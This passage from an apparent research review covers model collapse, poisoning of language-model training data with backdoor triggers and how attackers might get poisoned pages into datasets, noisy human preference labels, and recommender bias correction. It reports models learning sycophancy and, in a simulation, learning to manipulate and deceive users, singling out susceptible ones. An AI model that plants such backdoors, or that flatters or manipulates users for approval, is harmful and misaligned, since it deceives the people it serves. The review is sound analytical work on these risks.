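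This difference explains much of the dispute. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It compares a model trained on a mixture with one trained on the same amount of real data, and it counts any data whose distribution differs from the real one as synthetic. The accumulated data above do badly in that comparison, but they do well when judged by whether errors grow without limit. *Position* (2025), which examines what researchers mean by model collapse, separates the two issues on which they differ: whether new data replace old data or join them, and what proportion of real data remains.

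Later work has mostly clarified when collapse happens. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, if each generation has enough samples. It also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though the data accumulate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that no fixed sample size can prevent collapse under pure replacement, and argues that even 1 percent of real data changes this result. In the simple case above, if each generation took 1 percent of its records fresh from reality and the rest from the previous model, the error would level off at about 50 times *σ*²/*n*. *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview, concludes that careful accumulation can avoid catastrophe but that synthetic data still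 make it harder for models to improve as they grow.

By 2026, the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about which case resembles the real world. Developers don't delete the old web when they collect the new one, which favours the position of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. But all these calculations treat a model's errors as random or as a shift in a distribution. If thousands of generated pages repeat a false claim about a vaccine, keeping the original data doesn't correct it. Keeping that data also helps only if developers can still tell which data are original.

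### Does filtering work?

Developers can try to remove bad documents before training. In an invented example, a filter catches 92 percent of poisoned documents and wrongly discards 1 percent of clean ones. The developer applies it to 260 million documents (roughly 260 billion tokens, at a thousand tokens each). Of 250 poisoned documents, 20 get through, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker would need about 3,100 documents to get 250 past the filter. The developer also loses 2.6 million clean documents, or more than 11,000 for every poisoned one caught.

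Losing 1 percent of the clean data could matter because the losses probably wouldn't be spread evenly. A filter that flags the allegation that the manufacturer hid deaths will also flag the health agency's rebuttal, which has to repeat the allegation to answer it. The model could then lose much of its best material on the question the woman asks.

Filtering by subject avoids that difficulty because the filter doesn't have to judge what is true. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data this way builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. This makes sense because fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous questions may leave the knowledge in place for further training to uncover, whereas a model that never had the knowledge would have to be taught it. But the approach suits only subjects that a model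 can do without. A health assistant needs to know about vaccines, so a developer can't filter out the whole subject to protect it from falsehoods.

Filtering pretraining data also doesn't remove errors that enter later. GPT-4o had already been pretrained before the experiments on emergent misalignment, and a few thousand bad examples were enough to change it. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that developers prioritize checking the data used near the end of training. These datasets are much smaller, so people can check a larger share of them.

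*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces misalignment to individual training examples. The examples identified as harmful were broadly the same across models, but the most influential ones differed between model families and sizes. A developer could therefore use a small model to find suspicious examples, but might misjudge which ones most affect a large model.

Monitoring a model's internal features may also help. With 5 percent bad data, the toxic persona feature rose even though the ordinary test detected no problem. However, the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they note that an unknown problem would be harder to find.

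Alber and colleagues filtered models' answers instead of the training data, by checking them against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. According to NYU Langone, this caught 91.9 percent of the malicious content that poisoned models produced in a simulation. The figure doesn't measure how many correct answers the check would flag by mistake. The method also depends on a reliable graph, which someone must update when medical advice changes.

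### What a real attacker would have to do

In all these experiments, the researchers put the bad data into the training set themselves. An attacker on the web can't be sure that a developer will collect a given page or that it will survive filtering. Anthropic argues that getting data into the training set has always been the main obstacle, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. On this view, learning that 250 documents are enough doesn't help attackers much.

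Attackers may be able to get data into a training set more easily than this suggests. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. They also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training data, so a filter searching for that response would not have found it.

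Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later fine-tuning that makes a model safe and helpful, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that larger models were more likely to retain backdoors, but those backdoors were not introduced during pretraining.

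The number of documents needed stayed constant while models grew 22-fold, to 13 billion parameters, but Anthropic says it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. A model with a trillion parameters would be 77 times as large as the largest of these. With the same recipe, it would be trained on 20 trillion tokens, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000002 percent of them.

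The artificial trigger may matter most for the vaccine case. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without fine-tuning, but an attacker would gain little from making a chatbot produce gibberish after a phrase that no user types. A new name, such as that of a new vaccine, might behave more like a trigger because there would be little clean text about it to counteract the false data. None of these experiments tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to check data on new medical products first.

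Attackers must choose their documents before training begins, while developers can examine both the data and the finished model afterwards. Anthropic also points out this advantage, but to use it, developers have to test the model on subjects an attacker would care about. The medical benchmarks and the general questions in the recipe experiment both missed problems that more specific questions could have revealed.

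## How reliable the human judgments used to train AI systems are

Even after removing every poisoned document from a language model's training text, a developer still has to teach the model which answers are good. When the woman with the vaccination appointment asks a chatbot whether the vaccine is safe, a truthful answer may be too long for her to finish, or so blunt that she stops reading. Developers usually judge answers by asking people to pick the better of two. But these raters make mistakes, share preferences that have little to do with quality, and want different things from an answer. Each of these affects the trained model differently.

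### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to score outputs, and its scores then train another model. In a common design that Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe, a language model with an extra part on the end turns a question and an answer into a single number. Raters never supply that number, only their choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. If answers *i* and *j* have scores θᵢ and θⱼ, then

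P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer a clear answer about the vaccine to a vague one, the clear answer's score ends up about one point higher. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Comparisons can also guide recommenders, and the volunteer project Tournesol collects them for videos.

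The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made, and small errors in training can change these predictions a lot. If raters prefer answer A to a very bad answer C 99 percent of the time, and answer B to C 98 percent of the time, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to B 67 percent of the time. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, examine what happens if the model learns a slightly different value for the 99 percent. If it learns 98.01 percent, it predicts nearly a tie between A and B. If it learns 99.99 percent, it predicts that A will win 99.5 percent of the time. (The paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995.) Comparisons with a very bad answer are the easiest for raters to get right, but they reveal little about which of two good answers is better.

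### Slips, shared tastes and different values

Suppose that on reflection people would choose an accurate answer about the vaccine over a misleading one 90 percent of the time, a lead of 2.2 points. If raters accidentally record the opposite of their choice one time in five, the data show 74 percent, a lead of only 1.05. In general, if *p* is the true share and *ε* the chance of a slip,

recorded share = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*) *p*

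Random slips move every share towards one half, but not past it as long as *ε* is below 0.5, so the better answer keeps the higher score if there are enough judgments. For close comparisons, the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*ε*)² times as many judgments as without slips, which is 2.8 times as many when *ε* is 0.2 and a hundred times as many when it is 0.45.

A developer who knows *ε* can undo the distortion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for DPO. If *L* is the loss on a recorded choice and *L′* the loss with that choice reversed,

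corrected loss = ((1 − *ε*) *L* − *ε* *L′*) / (1 − 2*ε*)

Averaged over random slips, this equals the loss on the choices raters meant to make. At *ε* = 0.5 the denominator is zero, and no correction can help because the labels contain no information.

Now suppose that raters never slip but all favor answers that agree with them. The accurate answer is one point better, but it contradicts what they already suspect, so they give the other answer an extra 1.5 points for agreeing with them. They then choose the accurate answer only 38 percent of the time. As with the star survey, adding more raters of the same kind would only add false confidence. The correction above does not help because it assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions.

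*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates both random and consistent rating errors. Its human raters add random noise to a true score, while its AI rater adds no noise but consistently uses the wrong weights. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), human raters often favor longer answers and fluent answers that are wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state while rating could distort many labels in the same direction.

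Raters can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60 percent want a detailed account of side effects and 40 percent want a short one, and each group gives its favourite a lead of three points. Together they choose the detailed answer 59 percent of the time, which the formula turns into a lead of 0.37. That small lead matches no individual rater, since every rater had a strong preference. A system trained to earn the highest score will tend to give everyone the detailed answer, including the 40 percent who prefer the short one.

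If raters choose the more detailed answer 59 percent of the time, they might all mildly prefer detail, or they might all strongly prefer it but choose the other answer by mistake about 40 percent of the time. The developer can't tell which from the percentage alone, and has to ask the same people again, ask for their reasons, or check their answers against something else.

### How often raters agree

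*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If each judgment independently departs from a person's settled view with the same probability *e*, the chance of a match is (1 − *e*)² + *e*², so a 68 percent match rate implies that *e* is 0.2. This estimate is rough because there were so few comparisons. The answers differed in how a chatbot used what it remembered about a person, and judgments of simpler qualities might be more consistent. Still, the result suggests that a good deal of the disagreement between people could come from each person's own inconsistency. The researchers then tested models only on pairs where raters had called one answer "much better", because weaker preferences were less consistent.

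Most studies compare different raters instead, often with a measure called kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters. It is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time. With chance agreement at 50 percent, kappa is 0.43. Experts agreed more about law (0.50) than about the arts (0.35) or daily life (0.37).

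A model trained on these labels might exceed 71.4 percent, which the paper treats as a practical ceiling. If the experts' errors were random and equally common, each expert would be right about 83 percent of the time and a majority of three about 92 percent. A model that had learned the right answers could then match the majority far more often than two experts match each other. If the experts disagree because they value different things, there is no right answer to learn and the calculation doesn't apply.

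*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a benefit from averaging crowd workers' labels for hate speech in German TikTok comments. Pairs of workers agreed at a kappa of 0.47. An expert who labelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels agreed with the majority at a kappa of 0.73, and on 96.3 percent of the comments where the crowd was unanimous. Majority voting seems to have removed much of the crowd's random error, but not any prejudice the workers shared with the expert.

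Raw agreement between people judging chatbot conversations is often low. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two large datasets previously published with only combined labels. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. However, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people.

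Better recruitment and training may account for part of the improvement, but the researchers also removed much of the disagreement before they measured it. They collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were far apart. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping those three would give a perfect kappa. The effect is weaker on the six-level scale the researchers used. The kappa of 0.89 therefore shows that the published labels are consistent, but not that people agreed about the answers.

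Experts don't always agree with each other more than other people do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 AI-written replies about mental health on eight factors. The reliability of their scores, on a scale where 1 means that the scores reflect only differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed systematically because each applied a coherent clinical philosophy of their own. Three psychiatrists can't represent the whole profession, but the study shows that hiring specialists won't necessarily give a developer one standard to train on.

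### What wrong labels do to the trained model

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how labeling errors affect training by adding them on purpose. They treated the choices of one large reward model as correct, corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of them, and trained a small language model on the result. They then used the same reward model to measure the win rate, meaning how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before this training. When fewer than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, adding another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the answers slightly when 45 percent of the labels were wrong, but made them worse at 50 percent.

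The factor 1 − 2*ε* helps to explain this pattern. Going from 20 to 30 percent errors removes a third of the remaining signal, while going from 40 to 50 percent removes all of it. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of random error, including one that made close comparisons more error-prone, and found that the kind mattered little. None gave the raters a shared preference, so the experiment can't show what happens when raters reward agreement. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a later proof that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured, which supports the finding for moderate error rates.

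Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary with who counts and how. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most error rates between 5 and 20 percent. Gao and colleagues cite a range of 19 to 37 percent for crowd workers. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 1.4 percent of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 percent in HelpSteer, 6.1 percent in UltraFeedback, 39 percent in HH-RLHF and 47.8 percent in SHP, which comes from online forums. The software detects labels that don't fit the rest of the data, so it can flag a minority's sincere choice as an error and miss a bias that everyone shares.

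Developers can try to repair unreliable labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training Meta's Llama3-8B on four datasets before and after applying each one. One of the best methods scored every pair of answers with six existing reward models and cleaned the pair if more than half of them scored the rejected answer higher. The table shows how a separate reward model scored the trained models' answers.

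| Dataset | Not cleaned | Doubtful pairs removed | Doubtful choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing doubtful pairs worked better than reversing their labels. When Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the doubtful HelpSteer2 pairs, they found many poor questions, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products that gave no information about them. Neither answer to such a question is worth imitating, so reversing the label doesn't help. Some of the original labels were right, and reversing them created new errors.

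Cleaning can also make a model worse. When the researchers removed only the pairs on which all six reward models disagreed with the rater, the score on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 6.32 to 3.27. Another method removed 10 to 40 percent of UltraFeedback and lowered the score at every removal level. The researchers had no set of known errors, so they could not count how many correct labels each method removed. And since they used reward models both to clean the data and to score the results, a bias shared by all the reward models would look like an improvement.

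### Answers that please

Training on the judgments of raters who like agreement would be expected to produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found that five assistants, now several generations old, praised a text more when the user claimed to like it and often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. In one dataset of human comparisons used to train assistants, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

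The study shows that the comparisons rewarded sycophancy, but not that human judgments cause all of it, since some was already present before that stage of training. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found sycophancy in 11 newer models, which endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In its experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted them more. A developer who asked those participants to compare answers would therefore have collected data that favored sycophancy.

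Hiring experts only partly solves the problem of unreliable judgments. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged 60 AI-written replies to people seeking emotional support. They agreed well on how much a reply soothed the user (kappa 0.80) and how much it offered another way of seeing the problem (0.69), but much less on how much it endorsed the user's position (0.40, with an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 0.64). A developer would need to measure endorsement to keep sycophancy down.

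Many services also learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by their users, who, unlike paid raters, judge their own conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) simulated such training, with a language model playing the users. The trained models learned to manipulate and deceive to win approval. When only a small minority of users rewarded this, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

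Training a model on user approval can teach it to flatter only the people who respond well to flattery. In an invented example, 95 percent of users approve of honest answers 80 percent of the time and of flattering ones 60 percent of the time. The other 5 percent approve of honest answers half the time and of flattering ones always. Honesty towards everyone earns approval 78.5 percent of the time, and flattery towards everyone earns it 62 percent of the time. Flattering only the 5 percent and being honest with the rest earns it 81 percent of the time, so training favours that behaviour if the model can tell the groups apart. The flattery could go unnoticed, because average approval rises and a panel of 20 randomly chosen testers has a 36 percent chance of including nobody from the flattered group.

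The experiment used simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers designed, so it does not show how often real users teach a model to do this. But the incentive doesn't depend on the simulation, and it resembles that of the recommender that found the few viewers most satisfied by the cover-up film. If the woman tends to approve of answers that confirm her fears, a chatbot trained this way could learn to confirm them while giving her doctor an accurate answer to the same question.

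### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A problem of this sort reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, by the company's account, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller one that followed on 2 May.

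That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

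OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test and trial results and released the update.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same data as the training. OpenAI says such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users like being flattered, a model that flatters them will do well on all of these. The expert testers applied a different standard, and only they gave a warning.

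By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. In its first account it also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, but that may help only with flattery that users eventually tire of.

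OpenAI's account of its own failure is good evidence for some of these claims. Only the company knew which signals it had added and what its testers had said, and it had little to gain from inventing an admission that it released the model despite their doubts. Outsiders could see the behaviour, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the update as sycophantic. The cause is much less certain. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up signal and left everything else unchanged, and it hedges its explanation with "early assessment", "may have" and "likely". Outsiders can't check how much weight the signal had. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a major developer's tests can miss sycophancy, but only suggestive evidence that users' ratings produced it.

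### Noise to remove or information to keep

Developers have traditionally treated disagreement between raters as a defect. Shallow Review's overview *Data quality for alignment* describes the aim of this research as improving the signal from raters and reducing noise and bias, so that models become more robustly aligned. Much of the evidence on random errors supports this approach. If people contradict choices they made three days earlier, a model should not learn every choice as an expression of their values.

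Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements between annotators in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, were not mistakes. They sorted samples of the disputed answer pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Different preferences about length contributed to 38 percent of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to 14 percent and 24 percent, respectively. Other disputes came from vague questions or from disagreement over whether the model should refuse a request.

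Standard reward models do not reflect such splits. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority votes and found that it favoured one answer about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed. Even when most raters had called a pair a tie, the model gave the answer it favoured an average probability of 0.66. Training on every individual judgment lowered this to 0.58, but the model still did not distinguish pairs that divided raters from pairs on which they agreed. The researchers then built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and these detected disagreement better.

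*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* argues that the psychiatrists' disagreement carries information and that current methods are wrong to average it away. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) also treats experts' disagreement as part of what researchers should study, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase real differences between raters. Some preferences may be lost even before votes are counted. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that existing ways of collecting comparisons can't teach a model certain preferences at all. It adds that a model that can represent a preference may not always act on it.

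Whether disagreement among raters reflects error or a difference in values depends largely on the question they answer. If they disagree about whether a vaccine trial reported deaths, at least some of them are wrong, and treating their answers as values would partly reward false answers. When the question is how much detail to give a frightened person, averaging their ratings sets one level of detail for everyone without disclosing that choice. A single comparison often mixes both kinds of disagreement, because the more accurate answer may also be longer or less kind. Asking raters about accuracy, length and tone separately would make it easier to correct the errors and keep the differences in taste.

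Keeping every disagreement also risks keeping the false data that Farhadkhani and colleagues warn about, because a dishonest or careless rater can always claim to hold an unusual view. Developers who keep individual judgments can at least look for raters who contradict themselves or act together. If they store only the majority's choice, they can't do this, and they can't later find out whose values the model learned.

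### Judgments written by AI

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly have language models compare responses instead. Zhong and colleagues trace this idea to Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained a reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. In their method, Constitutional AI, an AI system judges responses against written principles. This leaves a much smaller role for human raters, whose judgments can vary with fatigue and mood.

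AI judges are more consistent than human judges. On 300 examples in *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other nearly 80 percent of the time, and AI judges more than 90 percent. People and AI judges agreed with each other around 80 percent of the time, and 90 percent in the best case. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), the combined verdict of several AI judges matched the majority of three experts in about 78 percent of cases. The paper concludes that this is no less reliable than one more human rater.

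High agreement among AI judges is reassuring only if they would make different mistakes. Many were trained on similar text and on each other's output, so they may make the same ones. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled several widely used datasets, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. If a hundred judges shared that preference, software that looks for inconsistent labels would find very little wrong. This may partly explain why UltraFeedback, labelled by an AI model, looks cleaner than HH-RLHF, labelled by humans.

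AI judges also don't reliably stop a model from learning to please its raters. Williams and colleagues tried using them to filter manipulative answers out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. Training in effect searches for answers that score well, and an AI judge's consistent errors are easier to exploit than errors that vary with a human rater's mood.

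Written principles are easier for people to read and challenge than thousands of separate judgments. A rule can openly require health answers to correct false beliefs, even strongly held ones, while a comparison dataset might teach the model to ignore that requirement. But people still have to choose the principles, decide what they require when kindness and accuracy conflict, and check that the model follows them. OpenAI's published principles explicitly discouraged sycophancy when it released the April update. OpenAI wrote afterwards that such goals "need to be backed by strong evals", and any test of whether an answer is too agreeable also needs a trustworthy judge.

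## What clicks, ratings and watch time reveal about users

Paid raters answer developers' questions, but a recommender learns mostly from people who haven't been asked anything. When the woman with the vaccination appointment opens the 40-minute film and stops it after 25 minutes, the platform records a click and a watch time. These don't show whether she would have preferred the doctor's talk, or whether she later regretted opening the film.

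### What the log leaves out

People can react only to what they see. If the doctor's talk never appeared on the woman's screen, the log contains no evidence of what she would have thought of it. If it appeared below the point where she stopped scrolling, the log may list it as a video she saw and ignored.

Even among the videos on the screen, people click the higher ones more often, which researchers call position bias. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, describe a common model of it, in which people click a result only if they look at its position and find it relevant:

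P(click) = P(looks at the position) × P(finds the result relevant)

Suppose everyone looks at the first result but only one person in ten looks at the tenth. If 30 percent of people find the film in first place relevant, and 60 percent would find the agency's clip in tenth place relevant, the film gets clicks from 30 percent of people and the clip from 6 percent. Raw clicks make the film look five times as relevant as the clip, when it is half as relevant. Dividing each click rate by the chance that people looked at that result gives the right figures.

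The platform can estimate how likely people are to look at each position by finding cases where the same result for the same query appeared in different places, perhaps because it was testing two versions of its ranking. If 12 percent of people click a clip when it is in fifth place and 6 percent when it is in tenth, people are probably twice as likely to look at fifth place. Comparing different items in different places is less informative. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), users of a platform for short-term jobs were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth recommendation as a favourite than the first. Nobody had randomised the order, so some of that drop may reflect worse recommendations further down, and the paper presents it only as consistent with position bias.

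People also choose what to rate. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues point out in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) that people usually watch and rate films they like, and rarely rate films they don't. In one public dataset they used, 944 people had each rated an average of about 6 percent of the 1,683 films listed. Four and five stars made up 56 percent of the ratings, and one star only 6 percent. These people would probably have liked the other films less.

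### Weighting each record by its chance of being recorded

If the platform knows how likely each person's reaction was to be logged, it can correct for the gaps by weighting the records, as it could with the answers to the star survey. Suppose video A comes from a popular channel, and 1,000 of the platform's 2,000 users are fans of that channel. Of the fans, 90 percent would like the video and 80 percent see it. Of the other users, 20 percent would like it and 10 percent see it.

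| | See video A | Like it | Weight | Weighted likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 800 | 720 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 900 |
| Others | 100 | 20 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 740 | | 1,100 |

In the log, 740 of 900 viewers like the video, or 82 percent. But if everyone saw it, only 1,100 of 2,000 would like it, or 55 percent. Inverse-propensity weighting recovers this figure by counting each record as one divided by its chance of being recorded (its propensity). Write *y* for a person's reaction, 1 for liking the video and 0 for not liking it, *p* for the chance that the log includes that reaction, and *N* for the number of users. Then

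estimate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *y*/*p* over everyone in the log

Weighting each logged reaction by the inverse of its chance of being logged corrects for missing reactions. If a person's reaction has a one in ten chance of being logged, it counts ten times when it is, so the person counts once on average.

Suppose video B appeals to 65 percent of all users, and fans and others are equally likely to see it, so its log also shows 65 percent. A leads B by 82 to 65 in the raw log, but B leads by 65 to 55 after weighting.

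The correction depends on correctly estimating each user's chance of seeing the video. If the platform wrongly believes that only 5 percent of the others see video A, it counts each of their 20 likes twenty times. A's estimate then rises to 65 percent, the same as B's. The platform could catch this mistake because the weights of all 900 viewers should add up to about 2,000, the number of users, but here they add up to 3,000. Schnabel and colleagues describe another version that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users. It gives 55 percent when the chances are right and 43 percent when the platform wrongly uses 5 percent.

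If none of the others see video A, weighting can't help because there are no records to weight. The true figure could be anything from 45 percent, if all the others would dislike the video, to 95 percent, if they would all like it. The platform has to give every video at least a small chance of reaching every kind of user, as with the trial displays for new videos described earlier. The drawback with health videos is that the platform will sometimes show people the cover-up film.

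Small chances of seeing a video also make the estimate erratic. When 10 percent of the others see video A, the weighted estimate is typically off by about 2 percentage points. When only 1 percent see it, about two likes represent 200 people, so one more or one fewer like moves the estimate by 5 points, and the typical error is about 7. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that deliberately setting small chances too high can help. If the platform treats the 1 percent as 2 percent, its estimate will be 5 points too low on average, but the typical error will fall from 7.1 points to 6.2 because the estimate will vary much less.

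### Tests against items chosen at random

A platform that controls which videos people see can calculate the chances directly. When people decide for themselves what to watch and rate, someone has to estimate them. Schnabel and colleagues offer a simple method that needs a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items. If *r* is a number of stars,

P(recorded | *r*) = P(*r* | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(*r*)

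Suppose the log contains 1 percent of all possible ratings. Five stars make up half of the recorded ratings but a fifth of the ratings in the random sample, so a five-star opinion has a 2.5 percent chance of being recorded. One star makes up a tenth of the recorded ratings and two fifths of the random sample, so a one-star opinion has a 0.25 percent chance. Each recorded one-star rating should therefore count ten times as much as a five-star one. The method assumes that whether people submit a rating depends only on the rating itself.

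The researchers first tested weighting on partly artificial data in which they knew every rating. They compared two sets of predictions. The first wrongly predicted five stars for some films that people would have given one star, and the second did the same for as many films that people would have given four. The first set was worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. But people rarely rate films they would give one star, so in the visible ratings the first set's error appeared to be only 0.011 and the second's 0.173. A developer relying on those figures would have chosen the worse set. Weighting the visible ratings gave 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

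They then used two real datasets that included ratings of randomly picked items, so they could train models on the items people had chosen and test them on the random ones. In the first, from Yahoo, 15,400 people had given more than 300,000 ratings to songs they chose, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten random songs. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. For the second, the researchers asked 290 crowd workers to find the coat they most wanted in an online shop, then to rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Here weighting cut the error only from 1.20 to 1.09. The Yahoo test had an advantage because the researchers used 5 percent of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how likely each rating was to be recorded. Ordinary logs have no random sample, so most platforms would have to estimate this from facts about the users and products, as the researchers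 did with the coats.

*Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) uses the same design. It trains models on an ordinary log called KuaiRand and tests them on records of items the platform showed to users at random. It reports that its method for correcting exposure did better than earlier ones and recommended a wider range of items.

Results from large working systems are less consistent. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) reported that weighting clicks for position bias substantially improved the results of a live search engine. Hager and colleagues had much more data, from over 1.2 billion search sessions on the Chinese search engine Baidu. They found a clear position bias, and correcting for it made their models better at predicting clicks. But the corrected models' rankings did not reliably match experts' relevance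 judgments better than those of uncorrected models. The choice of training loss and input features mattered more.

One explanation is that the experts and the users wanted different things. Another is that only 12.7 percent of the queries the experts judged appeared in the training clicks, so the models had to generalize to the rest. Poor estimates of position bias may also have spoiled earlier tests on the same data. The dataset's creators had used standard estimates from a software library instead of measuring the bias on Baidu, and their models ranked results worse than a random order did.

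Companies often report success in live tests on their own services. In a week-long test on the home page of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, *USD* (2025) found that correcting for bias in clicks raised a click-through measure by 35.4 percent in one block of the page and 14.5 percent in another. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) compared three corrected models with the existing one on a short-video platform, with equal traffic for each, and all three increased engagement. These tests show that the corrections predict behaviour better in practice, but not whether users were better off, because the researchers measured success in clicks and viewing.

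Live tests can also have selection bias. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) draw on experience at the gaming platform Roblox to argue that a new model usually starts at a disadvantage, because it serves only a small share of users and learns from data that the existing model shaped. The platform may therefore reject a new model that is actually better.

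### When a recommender learns from its own choices

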